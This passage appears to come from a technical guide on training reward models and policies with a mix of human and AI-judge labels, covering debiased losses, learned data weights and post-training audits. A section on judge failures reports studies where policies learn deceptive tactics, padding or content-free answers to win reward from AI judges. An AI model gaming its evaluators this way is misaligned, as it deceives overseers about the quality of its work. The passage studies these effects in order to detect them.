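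−[−log σ(m) + log σ(−m)] = log(σ(m)/σ(−m)) = m

since σ(m)/σ(−m) = eᵐ. The pair therefore adds w · m/n to the loss, which is a straight line. An ordinary DPO loss levels off once the policy fits the label, but this term keeps falling for as long as the policy lowers m.

In the win-rate example, 40 of the 200 doubly labelled pairs have conflicting labels. If a flexible policy memorized these 40 pairs and moved each margin by 10 towards the person's choice, the loss would fall by 40 × 10/200 = 2. For comparison, a policy that gave every pair a 50% probability would have a loss of only 0.69. If the 40 pairs were also among the 10,000 judge-labelled ones, the judge labels would add back at most 40 × 10/10,000 = 0.04.

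*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines the terms of a similar loss into one target per pair. If a quarter of the pairs have human labels, a pair whose human and AI labels differ gets a target of 4 or −3 instead of the usual 1 or 0. A predicted probability can't match these targets because it must lie between 0 and 1.

Regression on stars does have a minimum, but it can be far outside the rating scale. Suppose 200 of 100,000 judge-scored responses are anchors, and one anchor has a human rating of 2 and a calibrated judge score of 4. A model that could fit this response separately from all others would predict 4 − 500 × (4 − 2) = −996 stars for it.

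The main obstacle to this in practice is that a model can't treat every pair separately. If lowering the margin on one pair also lowers it on many similar judge-labelled pairs, the loss on those pairs rises. For a group of pairs that the policy can't distinguish, the loss is lowest when the policy's probability equals the corrected win rate. In the example, that probability is 0.54, which corresponds to a margin of 0.16.

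The correction can still fail when a group is small. Suppose the judge prefers the longer response in 90% of pairs of a certain kind, and five of those pairs are labelled by both people and the judge. If the judge picks the longer response in all five and people pick it in none, the corrected rate is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the loss again has no minimum.

Short training also helps. Xia and colleagues trained for two or three passes through the data in their main tests. Their proof assumes bounded rewards, and the proof for DeDPO assumes bounded margins, so neither covers a policy whose margins grow without bound. The parameter β doesn't prevent this growth, because it only scales the margins and adds no separate penalty to the DPO loss. A λ between 0 and 1 doesn't prevent it either, because it makes the slope gentler but leaves the loss without a minimum.

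A team that uses such a loss should therefore limit the margin in the correction term and stop training when the ordinary loss on held-out human labels begins to rise.

### Correcting a probability instead of a loss

Xia and colleagues' second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model. Its objective is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to the starting model's, minus β times the Kullback–Leibler penalty. Each round of training has four steps:

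1. For each prompt, sample one response from the current policy and two from the starting model. Average the judge's probabilities that the policy's response is better.
2. On the human-labelled pairs, average the difference between the judge's choice and the person's. Weight each pair by how likely the current policy and the starting model are to write its two responses, relative to the source of the human-labelled data, and cap extreme weights.
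3. Subtract this estimated bias from the average in step 1.
4. Update the policy to increase the result minus the penalty.

With capped weights, this objective can't improve without limit.

The method is also doubly robust, a property statisticians first developed for missing data. In large samples, the estimate is right if either the judge's probabilities or the weights are right. The remaining bias depends on the product of their errors. If the probabilities were off by 0.1 and the weights by 20%, the bias would be on the order of 0.02. The win-rate correction works with any judge for the same reason, since random sampling makes its weights correct by design.

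The last term of the debiased DPO bound is also a product, but it contains the disagreement rate, which includes disagreement by chance. Two raters who each independently choose A 70% of the time will disagree 42% of the time, even though neither is biased relative to the other. Errors in the weights can therefore affect this term even when the judge is unbiased.

Xia and colleagues prove that DIPO's estimate of the win probability has the lowest possible variance in large samples when judge labels far outnumber human ones. However, the proof assumes that the judge's probabilities approach people's as the data grow, so it doesn't cover a judge with a fixed bias.

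In the sentiment task, DIPO won 87.4% of comparisons with the starting model. The same kind of training without the correction won 79.9%, and training on all true labels won 96.4%. DIPO beat its uncorrected counterpart in all seven comparisons across the tasks, but by modest margins, such as 71.7% to 66.2% on summaries at low temperature. Sampled IPO, a simpler method that learns from fixed pairs and doesn't correct for bias, beat DIPO in four of the seven.

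A variant called DIPO+ adds an estimate from the human labels alone, and it beat DIPO every time. That fits the theory, since the best λ for labels with 40% random flips is far below 1. But DIPO+ sums two estimates of the same probability while leaving β unchanged. This also halves the relative strength of the penalty, which could account for part of the gain. All the "human" labels in these tests came from language models, and in the main summary and dialogue tests the same model also judged the results.

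### DeDPO for image models

Pham and colleagues applied a corrected DPO loss to two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. They kept the human labels for 1,250 pairs of images and had a vision-language model label another 3,750. The model's labels matched human labels on about 80% of pairs. The table gives average scores from PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer.

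| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, ordinary DPO | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

DeDPO did about as well with a quarter of the human labels as ordinary DPO did with all of them. The differences are small but much larger than the variation between 15 test runs with different random seeds (standard deviation about 0.01). On a second dataset, using all the human labels brought little or no gain over using a quarter, so the AI labels could add little.

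DeDPO's score changed little when the number of AI-labelled pairs increased from about 3,000 to 98,000 with the human labels held fixed. It went from 21.91 to 21.89, with a peak of 21.96, as one would expect if the human labels limit DeDPO's precision. Ordinary DPO's score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000.

The theory for DeDPO appears more favourable, giving an error that shrinks as the total number of pairs grows, plus a term in the fourth power of the judge's error. But the size of the loss depends on the share of pairs with human labels, which the theory holds fixed. If a team adds AI labels without adding human ones, the corrections grow in proportion, so the number of human labels still limits how far the error can fall.

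Pham and colleagues warn against using AI labels from a model trained on the same human-labelled pairs. Such a model may fit those pairs perfectly, which makes the measured error, and therefore the correction, zero.

Two further results make it harder to say why DeDPO works. When the researchers replaced the AI labels with true labels, 20% of which were flipped at random, DeDPO scored 21.72, slightly below the 21.76 from the 1,250 human labels alone. With the vision-language model's labels, which had about the same error rate, it scored 21.91. Labels from CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, agreed with people's only about half the time and should have made the result worse than human labels alone, yet DeDPO scored 21.90 with them on Stable Diffusion 1.5. CLIP's labels brought no gain on SDXL or on the second dataset.

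A team that corrects its loss should therefore also train a model with the same settings on its human labels alone. If the corrected model isn't better than this one on held-out human labels, the judge labels have added nothing, even if the correction removed their bias.

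## Learning the weights from trusted human labels

The formulas for loss weights require quantities that a team rarely knows, such as the squared bias of its judge on each kind of response. The team can instead search for the weights that make the trained model most accurate on a trusted set of human labels. Driss and colleagues did this for reward models in October 2026 and called the method dataweighting.

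### How the weights are learned

1. Give every training example a weight of 1.
2. Train the model on the weighted loss.
3. Measure the trained model's loss on the trusted set.
4. Calculate how much this trusted loss would change if each weight rose slightly. These derivatives are called metagradients.
5. Move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the trusted loss, but never below zero. Then return to step 2.

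Take the very long responses in the running example. Suppose the training data contain 100 human ratings of them, averaging 3.1 stars, and 10,000 calibrated judge scores, averaging 4.0. A model that predicts one number for the whole group will predict the weighted average m, which is 3.99 at equal weights. If very long responses in the trusted set also average 3.1 stars, the derivative of their squared error with respect to the weight of an example with target t is

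2(m − 3.1)(t − m) / W

where W is the group's total weight. A human label of 3.1 has a derivative of −0.00016, so raising its weight lowers the trusted loss. A judge label of 4.0 has a derivative of +0.0000016, so its weight should fall, but a hundred times more slowly. A judge label of 3.0 gains weight just as a human one does, because the calculation uses only a label's effect and not its source.

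In neural network training, a weight affects every later step, and following that effect through a whole run takes a lot of computation. Driss and colleagues therefore divided some runs into 10 or 20 segments and updated the weights after each, using only their effects within that segment. Much shorter segments made the results significantly worse.

Das, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, show that looking only one step ahead can favour the wrong data source. Their model has a single number θ, and the trusted loss is lowest at θ = 0. One data source pulls θ towards 0 and the other towards 1, so the first should get all the weight. Suppose training starts at −10, with a learning rate of 0.1. One step on the first source moves θ to −9, and one step on the second moves it to −8.9, which is closer to 0. If θ starts far enough below 0, updating the weights after every step drives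 the first source's weight to zero, while looking further ahead avoids the mistake. A biased judge's labels could look useful early in training for the same reason. Das and colleagues also prove that the best number of steps to look ahead grows with the length of training, though only for losses with a simpler shape than a language model's.

### When weights can correct a bias

Suppose that, for one kind of response pair, the judge picks the longer response 90% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. If each judge label for the longer response gets one-sixth the weight of a label for the shorter one, the total weights are 0.15 and 0.10, so the longer response has 60% of the weight, matching the human rate. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) proves that, under ideal conditions, there are weights that let DPO learn from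 noisy labels what it would learn from clean ones. It does not prove that training will find those weights.

If the judge always picked the longer response, there would be no labels favoring the shorter one to upweight. The team would then need human labels for such pairs or a correction to the loss itself.

### Predicting a weight from the text

A separate weight for each example is no help with examples that arrive later. Driss and colleagues therefore also tested a formula that predicts the weight:

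weight = log(1 + exp(a · φ + b))

φ is an embedding, a list of 4,608 numbers that represents the text, with 1,536 each for the prompt and the two responses. The method learns 4,609 values, the coefficients a and the constant b, and the formula always gives a positive weight. With 45,000 to 47,000 training pairs, the formula did about as well as separate weights. The researchers then used a formula learned on about 50,000 pairs to weight a set with 155,000 human votes, most of which had not been in its training data. The resulting reward models still did better than models trained without weights.

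The embedding represents the text but not who labelled it, so a single formula would give a human label and a judge label similar weights when their texts are similar, even where the judge is unreliable. The main tests of the formula also used only human preferences. For a mixture of human and judge labels, a team should probably fit a separate formula for each source.

### Results of the October 2026 study

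The training data came from Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two models. Driss and colleagues took 155,577 votes and had Gemini 3 Flash label the same pairs. Gemini's labels matched the human votes 68% of the time. For the mixture, they kept the human labels on 45,000 pairs and used Gemini's labels on 110,000 others. The trusted set contained 3,000 votes on difficult, specialized prompts, and the test set contained 547 more. The reward model had half a billion parameters.

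As the first section reported, the unweighted mixture did no better than the human labels alone, while the weighted mixture beat either source alone. Weighting also brought the Gemini labels, which did poorly without it, much closer to the human labels. The order of the results is plausible, but 547 pairs are too few to measure small differences precisely.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) also found no benefit from unweighted mixing. They had $13,000 to spend on training data. Human-labelled pairs cost about $1.30 each, and pairs that language models had both written and labelled cost one or two cents. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write summaries, which a language model then compared with reference summaries. Models trained on mixtures won 52% to 56% of these comparisons, while the best human-only model won 59% and the best synthetic-only model won 72%. Banerjee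 and colleagues advise developers to commit to one source, but they did not try weighting the mixture.

The largest improvement that Driss and colleagues report used no AI labels. They trained on all 155,000 human votes and learned the weights from 6,796 trusted pairs on science, math and coding, labelled by qualified annotators or by checking the answers. The weights reduced the loss on another 6,796 such pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model was barely better than guessing. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct answer rose from 52% to 57%. This shows that weights can adapt general data to a specialty, which is a different problem from correcting a judge.

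Weighting examples worked better than discarding the least useful ones. In a similar test on science and coding, the best selection method reached a loss of 0.619, compared with 0.578 for learned weights. Strict selection could also introduce a length bias. When one method, TracIn, kept only the 10% of pairs it scored highest, the shorter response was preferred in 81% of them, compared with 40% in the full data. With only those pairs, the loss rose to 1.74.

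Weights learned with the small model also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers applied the weights unchanged, so they did not have to compute metagradients for the larger models. These tests used 45,000 or 155,000 human votes plus 5,000 science and coding pairs.

The trusted loss can measure something different from the training loss. In one experiment, Driss and colleagues trained the reward model on pairs as usual but chose the weights so that its average rewards would correctly rank the language models that wrote the responses. The rank correlation with the true order rose from 0.54 to 0.63. Training the reward model directly on the ranking objective gave only 0.33. A team could similarly train on soft preference labels and choose the weights that minimize squared error on trusted star ratings.

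### Cost and overfitting

Learning the weights takes several training runs, often five to ten, plus the compute for the derivatives. In a comparison on 77,000 human votes, the method needed 58 GPU-hours before it beat every method that used less compute, even with a model of half a billion parameters.

The main experiments also used several thousand trusted labels, more than many teams have in total, but the weights still overfitted. With 155,000 separate weights and 3,000 trusted pairs, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones improved the fit to the trusted set and worsened the fit to new data. In the example above, if the trusted ratings of very long responses happened to average 2.8 stars instead of 3.1, the weights would move the prediction towards 2.8. Driss and colleagues used another 100 labelled pairs to decide when to stop.

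All seven researchers list affiliations with companies that have an interest in the method. Three work at Hiddenweights, which develops automated systems for training data and rewards and is recruiting early customers. The other four list Arena, which supplied most of the data. The comparisons also leave out two simpler options, one fixed weight for all the Gemini labels and the bias-corrected losses of the previous section, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires a separate weight for each example.

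*DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Amazon, 2025) supports the general idea with a similar method. The method sets initial weights from a model's uncertainty and from disagreement between predictions, then adjusts them to improve results on validation data.

### Having people correct and steer the labels

People can also improve the machine labels before training begins, as Liu and colleagues did in *Skywork-Reward-V2* with their gold (human) and silver (AI) labels. The human annotators could consult search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. The team repeated this process eight times:

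1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, find similar pairs in a pool of unverified data. A pair that the reward model gets wrong brings in eight. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p above 0.5, the number is 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a probability of 0.6 brings in four pairs and 0.95 brings in one.
3. Show several language models some similar gold pairs with their human labels, then have them label the new pairs and combine their answers.
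4. Add these labels to the silver set, and any new human labels to the gold set.

The second step directs the labelling towards the reward model's mistakes, and the third shows the judges how people decided similar cases. To test the approach, the team relabelled the gold pairs in four ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
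|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone, without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures measure agreement with the gold labels, not accuracy against an independent truth. The team's own annotators made those labels and could use language models, so the comparison probably favors methods that use them too. The language models were also shown examples from the gold set, and may have learned its annotators' habits. People working alone may have disagreed with the gold labels without being wrong, especially on subjective pairs.

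Public benchmarks are a more independent test. After eight rounds, filtering the data with human guidance raised the reward model's average score from 71.0 to 79.0, while filtering with language models and a reward model alone raised it to 74.2. When the team also trained on rejected pairs with their labels reversed, the model scored 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without it, a wider gap.

Human labels helped much more when annotators had good support. In a single-round test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and to 3.2 points with the full procedure, which let them use search engines and language models.

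The team then extended the labelling to tens of millions of pairs without further human work. It used two reward models, one trained only on gold labels, to decide which existing labels to keep and which to reverse. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones.

Liu and colleagues used fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, at $0.10 to $0.70 per label. They prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that annotators could not decide. They warn that their fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences.

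### Dividing a fixed human budget

A few hundred human labels may help little when used as ordinary training data. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries won 41% of comparisons before training and 20% after training on 230 human-labelled pairs. The win rate took about 6,000 pairs to recover. A small number of labels can be more useful for guiding how other data is used.

Driss and colleagues tested this with 33,000 ordinary human votes and up to 6,796 science and coding pairs. They compared training on all of the specialized pairs, using all of them to learn weights, and using 250 to learn weights while training on the rest. The last option gave the lowest test loss at every budget. They tried only one split size, and all the labels came from human preference data or answer checks. For a team with an AI judge, 250 pairs is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it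 hasn't been shown to be the best number.

The team in the running example could divide its 1,000 rated responses like this:

| Use | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Training labels, which also serve as anchors | 550 |
| Trusted set for choosing the weights | 250 |
| Trusted set for the final check | 200 |

The training labels can also serve as anchors if the judge scores the same responses. That gives the team more than the one or two hundred anchors a simple calibration map needs. The two trusted sets have to stay separate because the weights will partly fit the noise in the set used to choose them.

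Holding back 450 ratings raises the lowest error a team can reach, but it can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example with 250 kinds of response, training on all 1,000 human ratings with the best loss weight for judge labels gave an expected squared error of 0.17. With 550 ratings, the lowest possible error is 0.20, but a team that held nothing back and left the loss weight at 1 would get 0.25. A team that holds ratings back can also add the 250 ratings to the training data after choosing the weights, which lowers the error to 0.18.

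With so few trusted ratings, the team should learn only a few weights, perhaps one for the judge's labels on each broad type of task. It can do this without metagradients by training with several loss weights, such as 0.02, 0.1 and 1, and keeping the one with the lowest trusted loss. In the same example, the team could easily tell from 250 ratings that using the judge is better than training on the human ratings alone. It could not reliably tell whether a weight of 0.02 or 0.1 is better, since the expected errors differ by 0.03 and the standard error of that difference is also about 0.03, but choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

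The trusted responses should be a random sample of the responses the model will have to handle, because the weights adapt to them. Other methods choose which items people label. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, which predicts how well reward models would do with different mixtures of human and AI labels and then selects which pairs to send to people. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) derive how to split a budget between true labels and human comparisons of AI outputs. These methods suit the training labels better than the trusted set, where choosing only difficult items would distort the weights.

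The trusted set also needs the most careful raters, since human labels are not always reliable. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on preferences inferred from Reddit scores, and in all three model families the trained models did worse than the untrained one. For choosing weights, one careful rating for each of 250 responses is more useful than three for each of 83, because it covers more kinds of response with about the same number of ratings.

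If the team also wants to show its judge human-labelled examples, as Liu and colleagues did, it should take them from the 550 training labels and always exclude the item being scored. The examples change how the judge scores, so the team has to finalize them before it fits the calibration map.

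## What goes wrong when judge labels are taken as the truth, and how to check

All the human ratings the team has used so far, including the 200 it held back for the final check, are of responses written before training. The team can use them to measure how well the reward model predicts people's opinions of such responses. But training makes the policy more likely to write high-reward responses, including ones the judge overrates. A calibration map that was right before training can therefore be wrong afterwards, even if the judge and people's tastes stay the same.

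### How training makes a correct map wrong

Suppose 10% of the responses with a judge score of 9 are padded with repetition and needless detail. People give the padded responses 3.6 stars on average and the others 4.6. The overall average is 0.1 × 3.6 + 0.9 × 4.6 = 4.5 stars, so the map correctly converts a 9 to 4.5.

Now suppose the policy would normally write a plain response with a judge score of 8, and padding it raises the score to 9. People would give the plain version 4.1 stars and the padded version 3.6, but the map gives them 4.0 and 4.5. Because padding raises the reward by half a star, training makes it more common, even though it lowers the human rating by half a star. Once 80% of the responses scored 9 are padded, they average 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 4.6 = 3.8 stars from people, while the map still gives them 4.5.

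This is a failure of transport, meaning a map fitted on one set of responses does not hold on another. Landesberg and Narayan stress that transport can fail even when the prompts are identical, because a new policy's responses differ in style and the judge's bias depends on style. Putting a reward model between the judge and the policy does not help if its training targets came from the map, because it has learned to overrate padded responses too.

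### Policies that gain reward without gaining quality

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a policy on mathematics problems whose answers they could check. The policy's reward came only from the verdicts of a fixed, weaker judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions used the same deceptive tactic. The researchers point out that a team without known answers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so it would not know when to stop training.

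The researchers had more success when they also trained the same policy as a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked about 2 points higher and then stayed high. However, in early trials the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its word count.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks without checkable answers, using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold" judge in place of people. They fine-tuned smaller judges to reproduce the gold judge's 0-to-9 scores, trained policies against the smaller judges, and had the gold judge grade the policies' responses.

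When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum reward of 9. Their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold scores kept rising, which looked like success. The researchers then read more than 100 responses from one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that they did not do what users had asked and were written to get high scores from the judge. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. Policies trained from two other models scored lower on the benchmark, so training does not always produce such a strategy.

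A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict any of this. The table gives that agreement as Krippendorff's α.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning, with scoring rubrics | 0.897 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 0.893 | Rose |
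| 8 billion, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 0.860 | Fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 0.859 | Rose |

The gold scores rose only when the training judge had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. Such a judge probably also picks up the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool one can fool both. The study shows that a good grade from a second AI judge is weak evidence of quality, though not how far human ratings would have fallen, because no people rated the responses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that AI judges gave reward even to answers with no content, and that such answers collapsed a training run.

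Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap in models that answer questions about images, though most of their rewards came from simple rules rather than AI judges. When they rewarded only the format of answers about charts, reward grew 4.7-fold and accuracy only 1.1-fold. In several settings, responses that earned more reward than the starting model's response to the same prompt failed more often than responses overall. This suggests that training was creating failures, not just leaving old ones in place. A team can run a similar check by reading the responses whose judge scores rose most during training.

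### Which biases judges have now

Judge biases have changed since 2024, so older findings can mislead a team about what its policy will exploit. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had judges compare two answers and counted how often a change that should not matter altered the verdict. They subtracted the verdict changes that occurred when they sent the same prompt again. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five language models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two from 2024.

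GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five of the 2026 models penalized padding, sometimes enough to reject the better answer. The judge in the running example, which overrates padding, is therefore not typical of the newest models in this test. Other recent judges still favor longer answers, though, including the one that Kenton and colleagues' critic exploited. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges of combined text and images were more sensitive to length than to order, and that some strongly favored verbose answers.

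Tone and citations still affect the 2026 models about as much as they affected the older ones. Lukassen and colleagues made up the citations, so a judge may be right to treat them as unreliable. The emotional rewrites may also have made some answers less clear.

The study also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The models with better-calibrated probabilities were no less biased. In four of the tests, on about a fifth of the prompts, the change made to the answer moved the probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. A team that counts only changed verdicts would miss these shifts, which would affect training if the probabilities were used as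 rewards or soft preference labels.

All these tests used pairs of answers, so a team whose judge scores single responses needs its own test. It could take 100 plain responses, pad each one without adding information, and have the judge score both versions. If the padded versions average a point higher and people don't also prefer them, the policy can exploit the judge's bias toward length.

Judges also tend to favor models from their own family, but this bias is easy to mismeasure. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look biased by 16 percentage points and Yi look unbiased, because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. The researchers then compared the support each family's answers got from their own family's judge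 and from the other three judges. By this measure, all four judges favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and accounting for human judgments of quality did not reduce the bias. These are older models, and 55% of their verdicts changed when the order of the answers was swapped, so the figures may not apply to current judges.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also give inflated scores to a model trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this "preference leakage" in *Preference Leakage*, and distinguish three relations between the judge and the model that produced the data: they are the same model, one has learned from the other, or both belong to one family.

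To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write responses to the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set. The three larger models then judged the students against one another. The leakage score compares a judge's win rate for its own student with the average of that rate and another judge's win rate for the same student. The score is the difference divided by the average. If two students were equally good and each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins, the average would be 50% and the score would be 24%.

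The scores below are for students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation of the model that wrote the training data to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's responses | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage as a pair, so the effect is not universal. Leakage grew with the share of the related model's responses in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

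In these tests the larger models wrote the responses that the students learned to imitate, whereas the judge in the running example only labels responses. In the test closest to that setup, the larger models chose between pairs of responses and the students trained on those choices with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, equivalent to each judge giving its own student 52.6% of the wins against an equally good one. This effect is small, but it could decide a close comparison between two versions of a policy.

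Judges did little better than chance at recognizing their own students' responses, so asking a judge whether it has a conflict of interest would not work. A small text classifier identified which of the three students wrote a response 82% of the time. Rewriting responses to remove their style roughly halved the leakage for GPT-4o and Gemini. Telling a judge to avoid the bias did not help. The best remedy was to adjust the judge's scores using held-out data, which reduced bias, measured against human labels, from 17.8 to 7.3.

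### Circular evaluation

Evaluation is circular when the judge that labelled the training data, or a related one, also grades the trained model. In the running example, suppose training turned every plain response scored 8 into a padded one scored 9. The judge's scores would rise from 4.0 to 4.5 stars, while people's ratings would fall from 4.1 to 3.6. Grading more responses with the same judge would make the wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

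*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that using judges for both training and testing blurs the boundary between the two. It adds that in alignment work the judge is typically related to the model being trained, because teams use an off-the-shelf model or an earlier version of their own as the judge. Circularity can also arise by accident, and *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) mentions shared underlying models and similar prompts as causes. It found that a judge from another model family helped when that judge also had to base its assessment on source documents.

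It is therefore worth grading results with a different judge from the one that supplied the training labels, but the two may not be fully independent. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the training labels and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for grading, which the paper describes as separating the two signals. Li and colleagues, however, found some leakage between models from the same family, as these two are. The paper also compared its reward model with human annotations of 100 samples, which is a more convincing check because people supplied the answers.

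### Auditing the map on new responses

To find out whether the map still holds, the team needs fresh human ratings of the new policy's responses:

1. Draw prompts at random from those the policy will have to handle, and have the new policy answer them.
2. Have people rate the responses without seeing the judge's scores, and correct the ratings for severity as before.
3. Subtract the calibrated judge score from each star rating. The difference is the residual.
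4. Test whether the mean residual is zero, first overall and then within subgroups.

If padding lowers the human rating by one star at every judge score, as it does at 8 and 9, raising the padded share from 10% to 80% gives a mean residual of −0.7. In the running example, the residuals have a standard deviation of 1.41 stars, so the mean of 50 has a standard error of 0.20. A shift of −0.7 is 3.5 standard errors from zero, so it is very likely to show up.

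Smaller shifts need many more labels. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ stars if it collects about

n = (2.8 × 1.41 / δ)²

labels. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the false-alarm rate, and 0.84, for the chance of detection.

| Shift in stars | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 174 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | about 1,560 |

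Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each policy. In the running example, 50 labels are enough to detect a shift of 0.56 stars, and 200 are enough to detect a shift of 0.28. A nonsignificant result from a small audit doesn't prove that the map holds. If 50 labels give a mean residual of −0.1, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.3. The team should decide beforehand how large a shift it can tolerate, then check that the whole interval is within that limit.

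The overall mean can also hide errors that cancel. Before training, the residuals at judge score 9 averaged −0.9 stars for padded responses and +0.1 for plain ones. Because 10% of the responses were padded, the overall mean was zero. The team would probably have found the error before training the policy if it had tested about 20 padded anchors separately.

Sensible subgroups to start with are length, task, tone, use of citations, and groups of users whose tastes may differ. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reports that several judges looked reasonably well calibrated on pooled data, and that pooling can hide substantial errors within individual domains. Landesberg and Narayan also suggest testing the residuals within ten bands of the score. Each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent subgroups, each tested at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least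 one false alarm is 40%, so the team should use a stricter threshold, such as 0.5%. Subgroup tests also need more labels. If 390 labels cover four tasks equally, each task has about 98, enough to detect a shift of 0.4 stars.

Looking at the results after every new label causes a similar problem. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated audits that recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 tasks. The interval contained the true value after every task in only 53.5% of the runs. An interval designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5%, but was wider. The simplest solution is to fix the number of labels in advance and test once.

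### Why a new audit is better than a more detailed map

Ameur and colleagues also tested the common practice of measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them. Their setting is AI agents, which complete tasks in many steps, with a judge deciding whether each attempt succeeded. Suppose that in the calibration data the judge approves 90% of successes and rejects 80% of failures. The standard correction for an agent's success rate is

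(approval rate + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1)

Now suppose an agent works in longer sequences and succeeds half the time. If the judge approves only 60% of its successes and 20% of its failures, it approves 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40% of its attempts. The corrected success rate is (0.4 − 0.2)/0.7 = 29%, although the true rate is 50%.

Such large changes can happen with real judges. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges correctly labelled 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest attempts but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In their own test with four partly simulated agents, the corrected success rates were off by as much as 24.5 percentage points. The 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and the correction never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 runs. When people labelled a random sample of each agent's attempts,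 the bias stayed below 0.3 points and the intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time.

A more detailed correction was less accurate than collecting human labels for some of the new attempts. The researchers divided attempts into 48 kinds by length, task and tool use, and estimated the judge's error rates for each kind. The average error was 19 points with 600 calibration labels and still 8 with 4,800. With human labels for a random 12% of the new attempts, it was about 2. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers from the same judge would not reliably help either, because repetition strengthens whatever tendency the judge has on a given kind of attempt, right or wrong.

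### The Causal Judge Evaluation experiment

Landesberg and Narayan tested calibration and auditing together on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five policies answered every prompt:

- Llama 3.3 70B, whose responses served to fit the map
- the same model with a different random seed
- the same model with a different system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a version of Llama set up to give confusing, unhelpful answers

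GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, from 0 to 1, so the results do not show agreement with people.

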